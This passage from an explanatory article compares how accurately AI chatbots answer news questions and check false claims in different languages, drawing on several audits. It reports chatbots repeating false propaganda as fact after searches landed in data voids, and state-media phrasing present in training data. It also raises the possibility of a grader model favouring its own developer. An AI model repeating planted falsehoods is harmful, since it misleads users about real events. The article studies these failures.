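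If the overall score is a plain average of the three languages with a maximum of 100, Claude Fable 5 must have scored at least 86 in each. That would rule out a very large gap between languages for the best model, but not a moderate one, and lower-ranked models could still have large gaps. The grader may also favour models from its own developer, Anthropic. Disinformation experts from the organisation Propastop checked its grading, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

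### News questions in 14 languages

The EBU study covers more languages than any of these audits. In late May and early June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the 2,709 answers. The most common problem was sourcing (31% of answers), such as a link to a page that didn't support the answer. Significant problems with accuracy appeared in 20%. Including answers to the broadcasters' own extra questions, only 17 of 3,113 were refusals.

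The EBU describes the errors as systemic across all the languages. Every broadcaster did find many errors, but the rates ranged from 26% to 67% across 23 groups of answers, one for each combination of broadcaster and language. With about 120 answers in each group, chance alone would produce a range of only roughly 36% to 54%.

The additional spread could come from the language or from the graders, since each group had its own. The assistants were also told to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, so a badly indexed website could raise the error rate. The study was not designed to compare languages, and it can't show whether the assistants were more accurate in English.

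Its clearest difference between languages is in links. Answers in English were significantly more likely to include at least one direct source. The Georgian broadcaster GPB also reported that the assistants rarely relied on its site, even when told to, and mostly used English-language summaries instead.

### How web search can narrow or widen the gap

A model that learned little about dengue from Nepali text no longer has to rely on its training if it can look up the facts. It can also search in languages the user doesn't read. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that he has seen chatbots find the only existing debunk of a conspiracy theory, which was written in Turkish, and summarise it in the user's language.

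This only helps if the chatbot does search. In the ISD election study, about a third of the answers without any citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish. Such answers probably came from memory. The mix of sources was otherwise much the same in both languages, so worse sources can't explain much of the Spanish gap. (The comparison isn't a controlled one, since the chatbots may have skipped the search on different questions from those they looked up.)

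Search can also make a chatbot less accurate by giving it false evidence. Propagandists can exploit a data void, a topic on which a search returns little reliable material. Lawfare describes false stories that Ukraine's president had used stolen aid to buy a superyacht called "My Legacy" and a hotel and casino in Cyprus. Few reliable pages contain such specific phrases, so a search for them mostly finds the propaganda. Several chatbots repeated the stories as fact and cited Russian sites. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

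The number of reliable sources can vary with the language of the search. In NewsGuard's audit, the Chinese edition of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, appeared nine times in the Mandarin answers, while no edition appeared in the English ones. Lin and Blachez conclude that state-controlled Mandarin sources explain the gap. Mandarin already has plenty of text, so the usual remedies for a low-resource language would do little here, and searching in English as well would probably help more.

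The results by subject complicate this explanation. The chatbots made the most errors about Taiwan, but the gap between languages was smaller there (5 points) than on Western events (10 points). This may be because independent reporting on Taiwanese politics is scarce in English too, so English speakers also get bad sources. Copilot, for example, supported the petition story with an article from AmigoNews, an English-language site that French investigators say is run by Chinese state media employees. If so, search would widen the gap most where one language has good coverage and the other doesn't. With only five claims per subject, though, the difference could be due to chance.

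Propaganda can also reach a model through its training data, and turning search off would not remove that influence. A May 2026 study in *Nature*, cited by both NewsGuard and NPR, found that models described China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. Nearly a quarter of the material about Chinese leaders and institutions in a widely used training dataset overlapped substantially with the phrasing of state-coordinated media.

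None of these audits asked the same questions in two languages with search on and off, so the net effect of search on the gap between languages is unknown. Comparing older and newer versions of the chatbots wouldn't isolate that effect either, because developers gave them web access and, in the same year, made them less likely to decline questions, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). The chatbots became more accurate on some prompts and repeated more falsehoods on others, and either change could have caused these results.

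### Languages and models without a test

The audits mostly cover languages with plenty of text. The EBU study includes Georgian and Lithuanian, which are among the smaller languages covered, and Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) tried four questions in Latvian and Russian on five free chatbots. No audit includes Twi, Amharic or Nepali, and none uses code-mixed or romanised claims. The narrow gap on false claims in Spanish is therefore weak evidence of how well the same products would handle false claims from a Nepali speaker.

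There also appears to be no published multilingual claim-checking test of any model released in the second half of 2026. *NaijaFacts* (November 2026) comes closest because it includes Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, but it tested whether they could recall statistics, not whether they could judge claims or resist propaganda.
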